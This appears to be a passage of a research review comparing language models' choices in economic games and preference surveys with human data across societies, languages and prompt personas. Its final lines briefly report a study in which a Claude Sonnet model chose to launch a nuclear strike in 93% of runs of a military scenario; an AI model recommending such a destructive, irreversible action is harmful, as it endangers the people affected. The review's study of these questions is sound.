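Here w is the weight on inequality, and the whole pot counts as 1. A responder offered the whole pot gets a utility of 1 − w/4 by accepting and zero by refusing, so she refuses if w is above 4. At w = 12, she accepts only offers between a third and three quarters of the pot. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt function, this one also allows for dictators who give 30%, which is the best choice at w = 2.5.

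Some responders in Accra and Sanquianga, as well as in New Guinea, refused offers above an upper limit. Everyone accepted all the high offers in only five societies. The upper limit was lowest among the Sursurunga, whose average offer of 51% was the highest of the second round. In *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, Bolyanatz discusses these results in connection with the Sursurunga's distress at perceived unfairness, which fits a dislike of inequality whether it favors them or the other player.

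### Whether the models' reasons and refusals match

The models' explanations were different. Mistral's advice to one person was to keep $1 of $10 and hand over $9, to maximize the chance of ending up with something. Many of the other explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected are similar, and in a revised version of their paper they conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of rejection. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but these explanations at least contain little about shared catches or debts.

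Fear of rejection also motivates people. In several of the first 15 societies, the average offer was just above the highest offer that anyone seemed at all likely to refuse. The Shona in Zimbabwe, for example, offered 44% on average, while the most pessimistic estimate of the offer that would earn the proposer the most was 40%. But fear of rejection gives people no reason to offer more than half. In the second round, no responders outside the Hadza and the Sursurunga refused an even split, so a proposer who raises her offer from 50% to 90% gives up a lot of money and barely reduces the risk of refusal. Among the Au, the higher offer would be more likely to be refused.

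We don't know whether models would refuse too large a share. Araujo and Uhlig asked only for the lowest share a model would accept, and the other two studies didn't use models as responders. Someone could easily test this by presenting a model with all eleven offers, as Barr and colleagues did with people. If a model turned down 90% and gave indebtedness as its reason, that would be much better evidence that it resembles the Au than any average offer.

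Llama 3.3 is the clearest example of why the comparison needs more than one number. Its average offer is 44% and its lowest acceptable share is 10%, almost the same as the 44% and 13% in Accra. But the model offered nearly everything in some cases and very little in others, while most people in Accra offered about half.

A model can also look less human than it is when it is compared only with students. In the tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o made ordinary ultimatum offers but would accept $1 out of $100, which few of the mostly American players would. That combination is normal on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report that most Yasawans would accept an offer of zero, although their own offers averaged 40%. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave half every time, which is more than Yasawans give and closer to the 47% given in the Colombian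 fishing communities of Sanquianga, where responders also accept low offers. On these three measures, GPT-4o in 2024 was closer to people in Sanquianga than to Emory students. But gifts in Sanquianga vary from person to person, and some people there refuse very large offers, which nobody has yet tried on GPT-4o in this form.

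## Models told to answer as members of a given society

A model's default choices, made when the prompt doesn't describe a person, would matter less if the model could answer like people from any society on request. A researcher who wanted to know how Peruvians would respond to a savings scheme could then tell the model to play a Peruvian. Persona prompts do change models' answers, but this approach works only if the answers differ between societies in the same way as real people's answers do.

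### A simulated Global Preference Survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) repeated the Global Preference Survey with language models in place of people. For each real respondent, the researchers wrote a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill, and told the model to answer as that person. For example, a 40-year-old woman in Lima who considered herself good at mathematics would have a model playing her. The researchers can therefore compare the simulated answers directly with the real ones. Amounts of money were in local currency. Each question went to the model in a separate request, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

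The researchers ran seven models between August 2024 and October 2025. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, answered the survey twice, in local languages and in English, which makes eight set-ups. The simulation covers 74 of the original 76 countries, but only the roughly 70,000 people who took the survey in their country's most common interview language. In some countries, few respondents have a persona in all eight set-ups, such as 288 of 1,000 in Rwanda and 316 of 1,000 in South Africa. Google's translation service produced nearly all the local-language prompts, so their wording may differ slightly from what people heard.

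### Agreement within countries

For each preference in each country, the researchers correlated people's scores with those of their simulated counterparts. A positive correlation means that people with higher scores tended to have counterparts with higher scores. If the models' answers were unrelated to the people's, about half of the correlations would still be positive by chance.

The table gives averages across the eight set-ups. Each slope is how much higher a person's score is, on average, when their simulated counterpart's score is one unit higher. A slope of zero means the simulated score does not help predict the person's score.

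| Preference | Countries with a positive correlation | Slope | Slope with country held constant | Slope with age, gender and skill held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 98.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Patience | 97.3% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Negative reciprocity | 85.3% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Positive reciprocity | 83.3% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
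| Trust | 50.7% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

For risk taking and patience, the models got the direction right almost everywhere. But a positive correlation can still be very small, and only risk taking has a slope above 0.1.

Within a country, the personas differ only in age, gender, region and self-rated skill, so any real agreement has to come from those four facts. When the researchers held age, gender and skill constant, the average slope fell from 0.09 to 0.02. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, based on the original survey, reports that preferences vary systematically with age, gender and cognitive ability. A model that predicts that young men take more risks than older women will therefore do fairly well in most countries, even without country-specific information.

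The models also exaggerate these differences. A one-unit rise in self-rated mathematical skill is associated with 0.03 more patience among people, but 0.17 to 0.29 more among the personas, depending on the set-up. Women score 0.10 higher than men on altruism in the real survey, but 0.42 higher among GPT-4o's personas and 0.45 higher among Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

Personas with similar descriptions answer almost identically. The trust question has eleven answers, from 0 to 10, but the personas in a typical simulated country used only about three. DeepSeek V3 gave all its Botswanan personas the same altruism score, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation there. The prompts caused some of this uniformity because they left out income, religion, family and most other things that distinguish one 40-year-old in Gaborone from another.

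### Why trust came out at 50.7%

The figure for trust is about what guessing would produce because it averages some set-ups that mostly got the direction right with others that mostly got it wrong. The last column of the table shows how much trust changes with each unit of self-rated mathematical skill.

| Set-up | Tested | Countries with a positive correlation for trust | Change in trust per unit of skill |
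|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2012 | | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Apr–May 2025 | 85.1% | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, local languages | Aug 2024 | 83.8% | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr–May 2025 | 75.7% | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Mar 2025 | 54.1% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | Apr–May 2025 | 36.5% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mar 2025 | 24.3% | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sep–Oct 2025 | 24.3% | −0.12 |
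| GPT-4o | Sep 2025 | 21.6% | −0.12 |

The values in the two columns fall almost exactly in step. People who rate themselves as good at mathematics are slightly more likely to think that others have the best intentions. GPT-4o and both Gemini models reversed this pattern, making personas who were good at mathematics more suspicious. This mistaken link between skill and suspicion, applied to every society, seems to account for most of the failure on trust, which has little to do with any particular culture.

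### Country averages

The models did much worse on differences between countries. The researchers checked whether the simulated data reproduced 18 published findings about individuals (for example, that women are more altruistic) and 35 about countries (for example, that people in richer countries are more patient). A country finding counted as reproduced only if the simulated result had the right sign and was statistically significant at the 10% level.

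| Set-up | Findings about individuals, out of 18 | Findings about countries, out of 35 | Correlation of national patience with log GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 13 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 9 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 | 8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 12 | 7 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14 | 6 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 5 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 4 | −0.29 |
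| GPT-4o-mini, local languages | 14 | 1 | −0.03 |

Together, the set-ups reproduced 94 of 144 findings about individuals (65%) and 53 of 280 findings about countries (19%). The published total for countries is 58, but the table's rows and columns both add up to 53. GPT-4o-mini prompted in local languages tied for the best score on individuals but had the worst score on countries.

The last column is the most damaging because the greater patience of rich countries is one of the clearest patterns in the original survey, and economists have written about it at length. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in English reproduced it, and much too weakly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers showed people in poor countries as more patient than people in rich ones. Even GPT-4o, the best of the eight on countries, reversed some other patterns. For example, trust rises with distance from the equator in the real survey (a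 correlation of 0.28) but falls in GPT-4o's answers (−0.52).

Random error can't explain this, because averaging over hundreds of personas would remove most of it. The researchers also split each country's respondents into two random halves and compared the halves' averages. The correlation was 0.99 for the personas, and the halves also agreed almost perfectly for people. Each model's average answers for a country are therefore stable, but often wrong.

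Models also differ in how they portray countries. The effects of age, gender and skill correlated at 0.82 on average between any two set-ups. But when the researchers divided countries into high and low groups on 15 cultural measures, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy, and compared the two groups' preferences, the average correlation between set-ups was only 0.30. It should have been higher if all the models were simply applying one Western idea of foreign countries.

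### How both results can be true

A model can capture how individuals differ within each country and still rank the countries wrongly. Suppose that in one country men score 6 on risk taking and women 5, while in another men score 4 and women 3. A model gives men 5 and women 4 in the first country, and men 7 and women 6 in the second. The model gets the gender gap exactly right in both, so its scores correlate positively with the true scores within each country. But the true national averages are 5.5 and 3.5, and the model's are 4.5 and 6.5, so it ranks the countries in the wrong order.

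The slopes in the first table suggest that something like this happened. If the models had captured national differences, removing those differences should have weakened the agreement. On average, removing them did not change the slope, and for patience the slope rose from 0.07 to 0.09, which means that the differences between countries in the models' answers had lowered the agreement.

Models seem much better at acting out a preference that the prompt names than at working out which preference belongs to a place. Jackson and colleagues reproduced the spread of human play by giving a model explicit scores for traits such as risk aversion. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* found a similar contrast in 2025 with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini. Both chose later payments when the prompt told them to be oriented towards the future, but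 they only partly adjusted their choices to a person's identity or location. So a researcher who already knows how patient Peruvians are could probably get a model to imitate them, but persona prompts are supposed to help researchers who don't know this.

### Better agreement in richer countries

The simulated survey matched people more closely in countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure. Population size and the number of internet users made little or no difference. The researchers treat the number of internet users as a rough measure of how much text a country contributes to the training data, so this result counts against the simplest version of the WEIRD argument, which is that models best imitate the people who write the most.

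The effect of income is also small. The correlation between people and their personas rises by about 0.009 for each unit of log GDP per capita, so it is only about 0.02 higher in a country ten times as rich as another. Part of this increase may come from gender differences rather than from better information about rich countries. In the original survey, men's and women's preferences differ more in richer countries, so a model whose personas show large gender differences everywhere will fit best there. This wouldn't explain why the models' national averages were also somewhat more accurate for richer countries, so the models probably do have some advantage there.

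Other persona studies have had similar results. *Beyond WEIRD* compared real and simulated answers to survey questions on sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation, and the answers from GPT-4's personas matched those of Americans better than those of Saudis or Emiratis.

The most encouraging result for a newer model also comes from the United States. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) showed a broadly representative sample of Americans and GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories that differed in such things as income, longevity and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can gain the same advantage by always picking the more popular story. If 60% of people prefer one story, such a model matches a person's choice 60% of the time, while another randomly chosen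 person matches it only 52% of the time. But GPT-5.4 also valued several features of a life similarly to the human sample, which picking the more popular story wouldn't guarantee. Repeating the experiment in Lagos or Lima would show whether newer models can also predict the preferences of other populations.

### Local languages and English

GPT-4o-mini is the only model that took the simulated survey in both local languages and English. The language made little difference for most preferences but a large one for trust, where the share of countries with a positive correlation was 83.8% in local languages and 36.5% in English. In English, the share was a few points higher for risk taking, patience and altruism, about eleven points higher for negative reciprocity, and five points lower for positive reciprocity.

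A programming error makes the comparison between the local-language and English runs unreliable, so it cannot establish that a model simulates trust better in a country's own language. During the local-language run in August 2024, the script treated a self-rating of zero as a missing answer and repeated the question until the model gave another number. The survey measures trust with a single self-rating, so no local-language persona could receive the lowest score. The researchers fixed the script before the English run almost nine months later. If the model had tended to give zeros to its more skilled personas, for example, discarding those answers would have hidden the mistake that appeared in the English run.

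Results from GPT-4o and the two Gemini models add to the doubt. These models answered in local languages after the fix, and their correlations for trust were positive in fewer than a quarter of countries, so local languages don't prevent the mistake in general. English prompts also reproduced seven of the 35 findings on differences between countries, compared with one for local languages, though the script error may have affected that comparison too. Rerunning GPT-4o-mini in local languages with the corrected script would answer the question cheaply, provided OpenAI still offers the same version.

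### The price of an hour in 193 countries

The models in the simulated survey date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, He and colleagues asked newer models to price an hour of waiting, using a simpler prompt in which only the user's country changed. Offers for accepting the delay ranged from $1 to $25 in steps of about 50 cents, and the price of the hour was the offer at which the model's answer switched from no to yes.

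The first two columns give the average price in dollars for users in Africa and Europe. The other columns give R², the share of the variation between countries that each measure explains on its own.

| Model | Africa | Europe | R²: GDP per capita | R²: average income | R²: patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
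| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Income explains the prices better than patience does in every model. The modest fit with patience may come from income, because richer countries tend to be more patient. National patience and log GDP per capita correlate at 0.63 in the Global Preference Survey. If DeepSeek V4 Pro set its prices by income alone, that correlation would produce an R² of about 0.32 between its prices and patience, and the actual figure is 0.30. By this estimate, patience explains nothing beyond what income does, though the estimate is rough because He and colleagues used other measures of both patience and income.

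The models aren't necessarily wrong to ignore patience. The patience scores come from questions about waiting for money, and a well-paid person may be happy to wait a year for a larger payment and still charge a lot for a lost hour. He and colleagues don't treat any of the three measures as the correct answer. The experiment does show that two of the models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, treat a country's name largely as a wage level when they have no other information.

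The models' prices for an hour depended on more than a country's wage level. Two models priced it below what GDP per capita would predict in all 12 South American countries, and all five tended to do the same for Asia. He et al. didn't ask people in these countries what they would charge, so the gaps could be errors or could reflect real differences in what people there would charge.

The price put on a user's hour depends more on the model than on the user's continent. Mistral Large 3's price for an African user's hour is fifteen times GLM-5.2's, and GLM-5.2's true price may be even lower, because the method counts anything under $1 as $1. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral put the price at $25, the top of the scale, for all 193 countries. The table leaves that wording out of Mistral's R² figures. Naming a country moves a model's price only part of the way towards the other models'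 prices for that country, whatever its starting price.

### Agents with ethnographic profiles

A country's name gives a model little information, so a fuller description might produce a better imitation. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja built six agents by adding cultural profiles to GPT-3.5. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, they report the detailed results and conclude that the agents' behaviour qualitatively resembles that of the real societies.

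The table's second column is González Bonorino and colleagues' summary of the fieldwork. Each agent answered yes or no to each of the eleven splits 100 times. The third column is the average of the ultimatum offers the agent agreed to make, weighted by how often it said yes.

| Society | Offers that people refused | Average offer the agent agreed to make | Offers of 10–30% that the agent refused | Times the agent agreed to give nothing as dictator |
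|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 24% | 55% | 77% | 7 of 100 |
| Machiguenga | 5% | 57% | 54% | 20 of 100 |
| Orma | 4% | 58% | 72% | 11 of 100 |
| Tsimane | 0% | 56% | 68% | 21 of 100 |
| Aché | 0% | 55% | 73% | 3 of 100 |
| Yanomami | no data | 46% | 91% | 1 of 100 |

The five agents with human counterparts behave almost identically to one another as proposers. Real Machiguenga offer 26% on average and real Aché offer 48%, but their agents average 57% and 55%. All five agents said yes most often to an offer of 60%, although the Tsimane agent said yes to 70% just as often.

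González Bonorino and colleagues find a statistically significant difference between the groups. But their test compares how often the agents accepted each level of offer, and agents can differ on that just by being more or less willing to accept offers in general. Out of 1,100 proposals, the Machiguenga agent accepted 330 and the Tsimane agent 181, even though their average accepted offers were almost the same.

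The dictator game went worse. Across all six agents and eleven splits, only 178 of 6,600 answers were yes. The agents turned down an even split 587 times out of 600, and they also turned down giving nothing and giving everything. No preference about sharing would produce that pattern, since a dictator has to choose some split. The prompt described an experimenter who "proposes that you give at most" a certain amount and asked whether the agent accepted, so the agents may have been rejecting the arrangement rather than the amount.

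González Bonorino and colleagues emphasize that the Tsimane and Machiguenga agents agreed more often than the others to give nothing, which they say fits societies where people cooperate mainly within the family. The human evidence contradicts this for the Tsimane, because no Tsimane participant gave zero as dictator. The Hadza agent was less willing to give nothing than the Tsimane agent, although small gifts are common among the Hadza.

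The responders come closest to supporting the method. Among the five societies with data, the Hadza refuse the most offers, and so does their agent. The levels are far too high, however. The Tsimane refused no offers in the field, even low ones, but their agent refused 68% of low offers. The gap between the Hadza and Tsimane agents is also too small to be statistically reliable. (The text of the paper calls it significant, but the paper's own table of comparisons does not.)

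The high refusal rates come from the default behavior of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which still strongly affected its answers after it was given a profile. Without a profile, it rejected almost every offer of half the sum or less, and as proposer it most often offered 60%. The profiles made it accept low offers more often, which was the right direction for all five societies, but its most common offer stayed at 60%. González Bonorino and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-3.5 and found no clear improvement, though they don't publish those answers.

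The profiles may be misleading. The search results for the Hadza included Wikipedia, National Geographic, a radio story about gut bacteria and a blog post on why the Hadza way of life is "depression-proof". González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that mostly WEIRD people write such pages. These writers tend to stress that the Hadza share everything, and the agent applied this literally. It accepted an even split 83 times out of 100 but an offer of 60% only 54 times, and the objection in one published explanation was that the agent would receive more than the proposer. In Barr and colleagues' tests, real Hadza responders accepted high offers, up to the whole sum. Hadza hunters also look for ways to avoid sharing, which admiring articles are less likely to mention.

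### Whether the model had already read the results

GPT-3.5's training data very probably included the field experiments' results. Henrich published the Machiguenga results in 2000, the first report on all 15 societies followed in 2001, and many books and articles have retold them. The web search could also have put the results into a profile. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't meet the usual standard for such tests, which requires that the model has never been exposed to the data it has to match. They argue that repeating known results would still be useful if it made the agents more representative.

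The agents mostly didn't repeat the published results. A model copying from memory would have refused nothing as a Tsimane responder and offered about a quarter as a Machiguenga proposer. Prior exposure can't have helped much, but it makes the few matches hard to interpret. When the Hadza agent refuses more than the other four, the model may have inferred this from the profile or recalled a sentence about the Hadza's high refusal rate.

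The Yanomami, who live in the Amazon forest of Venezuela and Brazil, offer a cleaner test, because González Bonorino and colleagues know of no such experiments with them. The researchers describe the Yanomami agent as the closest of the six to pure self-interest as a proposer, and they speculate that it avoids the games because exchange creates obligations. But the agent seems to have said no to nearly everything, even when a selfish player would say yes. As a dictator, it agreed to give nothing only once in 100 tries, and as a responder, it refused 91% of the low offers, although a selfish responder would take any positive amount.

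González Bonorino and colleagues propose profiling a society that nobody has tested and having the agent play the games before researchers run them in the field, so that it can't copy the results. The agent would also have to name an amount, as human players do, because an agent that refuses every split doesn't predict how much the Yanomami would give.

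## Prompt language and choices about risk and delay

Chinese speakers wrote most of the Chinese text that a language model learns from, so a prompt in Chinese might lead the model to reflect their habits of saving and gambling even if the prompt names no country. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) proposes more generally that if models learn patterns specific to each language from their training text, the language of a task may shape their choices even when the payoffs stay the same.

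This hypothesis is supported only if a model's choices move closer to Chinese people's choices when the prompt is in Chinese. If people in Nanjing have a coefficient of risk aversion, r, of 0.13, and a model prompted in English has an r of 0.36, then an r of 0.20 in Chinese would support the hypothesis and an r of 0.95 would count against it. A difference between the two languages is not enough, because any rewording might change the model's choices. Even if several models all became more cautious in Chinese, that consistent effect would not necessarily make them more like Chinese people.

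### Future tense and patience in people

The economist Keith Chen argued in 2013 that a grammar that separates the future from the present makes the future feel more distant, so speakers care less about it. His argument predicts that speakers of languages without this separation will be more patient about delayed payments. English speakers normally mark the future, as in "I will go to the cinema tomorrow", while German speakers can use the present tense and say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino" ("I go tomorrow to the cinema"). Chen compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and families, and found that those who spoke a language without a required future marker were more likely to save and less likely to smoke.

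Critics replied that related languages are not independent evidence. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish share an ancestor, and their speakers have much else in common, so counting them as three cases overstates the support. In 2015 Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen himself reanalysed the data with corrections for this. The link generally weakened and was no longer statistically significant under the strictest corrections, though it survived several other tests. English also fits the pattern poorly, because it marks the future but English-speaking countries are among the most patient in the Global Preference Survey.

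### GPT-4 in 22 languages

The first large test on language models used Chen's classification. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 version) and GPT-4 (June 2023 version) choices about delayed payments in 22 languages. Twelve of these languages require a future marker, including English, Russian, Spanish and Hindi, and the other ten don't, including German, Mandarin, Japanese and Malay.

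Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The extra delay ran from one month to three years, and the larger amount reflected a yearly interest rate between 5% and 200%. For a delay of one more year, the later payment ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. Goli and Singh alternated the order of the two options. They also inserted a ready-made reply in which the model agreed to take part, because the models sometimes answered that they had no preferences.

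GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and almost as often at 5% interest as at 200%, so it wasn't weighing the extra money against the wait. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh estimated discount rates only for GPT-4. In a second experiment, GPT-4 explained its reasoning before choosing. The last column of the table converts each discount rate into a present value.

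| How GPT-4 answered | Languages | Yearly discount rate, 95% interval | Value today of 100 tokens due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | No required future marker | 172–195% | 34–37 |
| Choice only | Required future marker | 195–221% | 31–34 |
| Reasons first | No required future marker | 121–137% | 42–45 |
| Reasons first | Required future marker | 130–147% | 40–43 |

GPT-4 was more patient in the languages without a required future marker, as Chen's hypothesis predicts. The difference is small, at two or three tokens in 100, and in the second experiment the intervals overlap, so the difference there could be due to chance. The estimate for the less patient group is also at the edge of what the experiment could measure, because the highest interest rate on offer was 200%.

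The objection to Chen's data applies here too, because the ten languages amount to only about five independent cases. Four are Germanic, two are Finnic, and Malay and Indonesian are very close relatives. Individual languages also differ far more than the two groups do. GPT-4 chose the later payment most often in Malay (29%) and least often in Russian (5%). The same was true of GPT-3.5 (37% and 7%), whose choices did not depend on the size of the reward. This suggests that at least some of the variation between languages has nothing to do with patience.

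Translation may explain part of the difference between prompt languages. GPT translated the prompts, and when Goli and Singh translated GPT-4's explanations back into English, "chip" was among the most common words in the explanations about risk. In some languages, the model may have interpreted "token" as something like a casino chip, which most people wouldn't count on receiving in three years.

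Goli and Singh compared GPT-4's answers in Danish and English with earlier human experiments, using real currencies. They had no human answers covering all 22 languages. GPT-4's discount rate was 129% in Danish with kroner and 119% in English with dollars. Danish doesn't require a future marker, so it should have had the lower rate, but the difference is within the margin of error. The human rates were 25% and 28% in two Danish studies and between 4% and 30% in the English-language ones. Changing the language shifted GPT-4's rate by much less than the gap between GPT-4 and either human group.

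### Later tests of waiting

The simulated Global Preference Survey provides a broader check, because the models answered in local languages in seven of its eight set-ups. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* had linked a country's patience to how its language marks the future. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* replicated this analysis and reports a correlation of −0.33 in the human data. None of the eight set-ups reproduced that correlation, and three of them (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini in local languages and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had a significant positive correlation of 0.22 or 0.23.

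The direction of the human result is unclear because the replication may have labelled its measure the wrong way round. The label is "weak future time reference", so a negative correlation would mean that people are less patient where the language requires no future marker, the reverse of Chen's claim. Under either reading, the models' answers did not reproduce the human link between grammar and patience. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was −0.01 when it took the survey in English, so answering in local languages moved the correlation away from the human figure, unless the script error in that run distorted the comparison.

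In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models, each acting as a user's assistant, decide whether to accept a refund in return for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The price in the table is the refund, in euros, at which a model was as likely to accept as to refuse. The third column gives the price after Cedro and colleagues reworded the English prompt so that the user asked for help in the first person.

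| Model | English | English, first person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

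Prompt language clearly changes these choices. Sixteen of the 18 prices in other languages are higher than the same model's price in English. But for Gemini and DeepSeek, the first-person wording in English had a larger effect than any change of language. Cedro and colleagues also found one case where adding or removing a single space changed Gemini's answer.

The table gives little evidence that the models learned how each language's speakers price their time. Chinese prompts produced the highest price of the four languages, or tied for it, in four models and the lowest in the other two. If the models had learned a typical value for an hour from Chinese text, they should agree more. It also seems unlikely that Chinese speakers would refuse €1,000 for an hour in a waiting room on a free day, as Llama and Mixtral did on the user's behalf. Cedro and colleagues had no human answers to compare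 with the models', and they point out that the cost of living doesn't explain the pattern either.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were far more patient than people on the standard questionnaire, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was far less patient. Nobody seems to have repeated the 22-language experiment on models like these, so it is unknown whether they still show the small effect of grammar.

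### Lotteries in four cities

One study of risk, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has the human data needed to test the hypothesis. The data come from four existing surveys in which people chose between lotteries. For each respondent, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1-mini a persona with that person's age, gender, education, income and city. The models answered each question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. They then estimated r, a measure of risk aversion that is zero for someone who ranks lotteries by expected value and higher for more cautious people.

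| City | People surveyed | People's r | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | not run | 0.64 | not run |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | not run | 0.80 | not run |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In English, GPT-4o was more cautious than the people in every city. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally too cautious, but o1-mini was less cautious than the people in Hong Kong. Its choices were also closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, except in Dhaka, where the two models hardly differed. The people in every city were nearer to expected value than GPT-4o was, so o1-mini may have resembled them more only because it was also nearer to expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that models trained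 to reason before answering, as o1-mini is, tend towards expected value more than conversational models do.

Chinese prompts made the models less similar to the people surveyed in all four comparisons. Three of the changes were small, but GPT-4o's in Nanjing was large. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's original list of ten choices, on which a person with the respondents' average r switches to the riskier lottery in row 5. GPT-4o's r implies a switch in row 6 with English prompts and row 8 with Chinese prompts. For o1-mini, r implies a switch in row 6 in both languages.

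GPT-4o's tiny change in Hong Kong is weak evidence about the effect of prompt language, because the survey there couldn't have detected a larger increase in caution. Each of its nine questions offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either 2,000 or 50. The most tempting gamble had a 30% chance of 2,000 and an expected value of 635, against a sure 100. Someone whose risk aversion (r) was above about 1.36 would take even the sure 100, and so would choose the safe option in all nine questions. GPT-4o's average r was already above that level in English, even though the prompt told it to focus on the difference in expected value.

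### Why Chinese prompts made the match worse

Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text and so missed linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese. That could make a model's answers in Chinese less accurate, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's r rose by 0.59 in Nanjing while o1-mini's barely changed. Both are OpenAI models from the same year, and they probably learned from similar amounts of Chinese.

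Prompting in Chinese may also have added little information, because the prompts in both languages already identified the Nanjing personas by city and country. This could explain why Chinese did not improve the match, but not why it made the match worse. Running the Sydney personas in Chinese would help explain the worse match. If their choices also became more cautious, the cause would be a general effect of Chinese prompts rather than a change in how accurately the model represents Chinese people.

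Translation is another possibility. Song and colleagues translated their English prompt into Chinese instead of reusing the wording that respondents had seen. The Chinese prompt they publish uses simplified characters, which are standard in Nanjing. It refers to nine lotteries, the number in the Hong Kong survey, so the Hong Kong personas probably received simplified characters too, although people in Hong Kong write mainly in traditional ones.

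The order of the options, rather than culture, could explain most of the pattern. Goli and Singh shuffled the options, but Song and colleagues don't mention doing so. Their tables show the riskier lottery on the left for Hong Kong and on the right for Nanjing. If the left-hand lottery was "Option 1" in the prompts, a model that leaned slightly more towards Option 1 in Chinese would look less cautious in Hong Kong and more cautious in Nanjing. o1-mini shifted this way in both cities. GPT-4o did so only in Nanjing, but its Hong Kong estimate could hardly register a change.

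Newer models are still sensitive to the order of options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and its variability. All twelve were risk averse and ranked the investments consistently. But changing an option's place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, which mattered mainly when the model was nearly indifferent. Swapping the two lotteries in Song and colleagues' prompts would show whether order explains the difference between their Chinese and English results.

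### What the human samples can support

Of the four cities, Hong Kong had the highest risk aversion and Nanjing the lowest, so Chinese speakers had no single level of caution that the Chinese prompts could lead a model to reproduce. To match the people better, o1-mini would have had to make more cautious choices for Hong Kong and less cautious ones for Nanjing.

The gap between the cities may not be real, however, because the surveys used different lotteries. Only Sydney and Hong Kong had the same questions, with the Hong Kong amounts 100 times larger. GPT-4o ranked all four cities in the same order as the people did, but it may have been responding to the lotteries rather than the cities. On the shared questions, people in Hong Kong were more cautious than people in Sydney, and o1-mini reversed this difference.

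The samples are also unusual. The Dhaka respondents were all male taxi drivers without a university degree, while 86% of the Nanjing respondents had a degree. The Sydney sample had only 64 people. A model could therefore match how Chinese speakers in general gamble and still fail to match these 145 people in Nanjing. So the results don't refute the hypothesis, although they are the most direct evidence on it and count against it.

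### The language a model reasons in

A model prompted in one language may reason in another. OpenAI's o1-mini may have reasoned in English about the Chinese prompts, which would help to explain why its answers changed so little, but researchers can't check this because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning.

An experiment with a very different kind of risk suggests that the reasoning language can matter more than the prompt language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model a military scenario and varied the prompt language separately from the language the model had to reason in.

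| Prompt | Reasoning | Runs in which the model chose to launch |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
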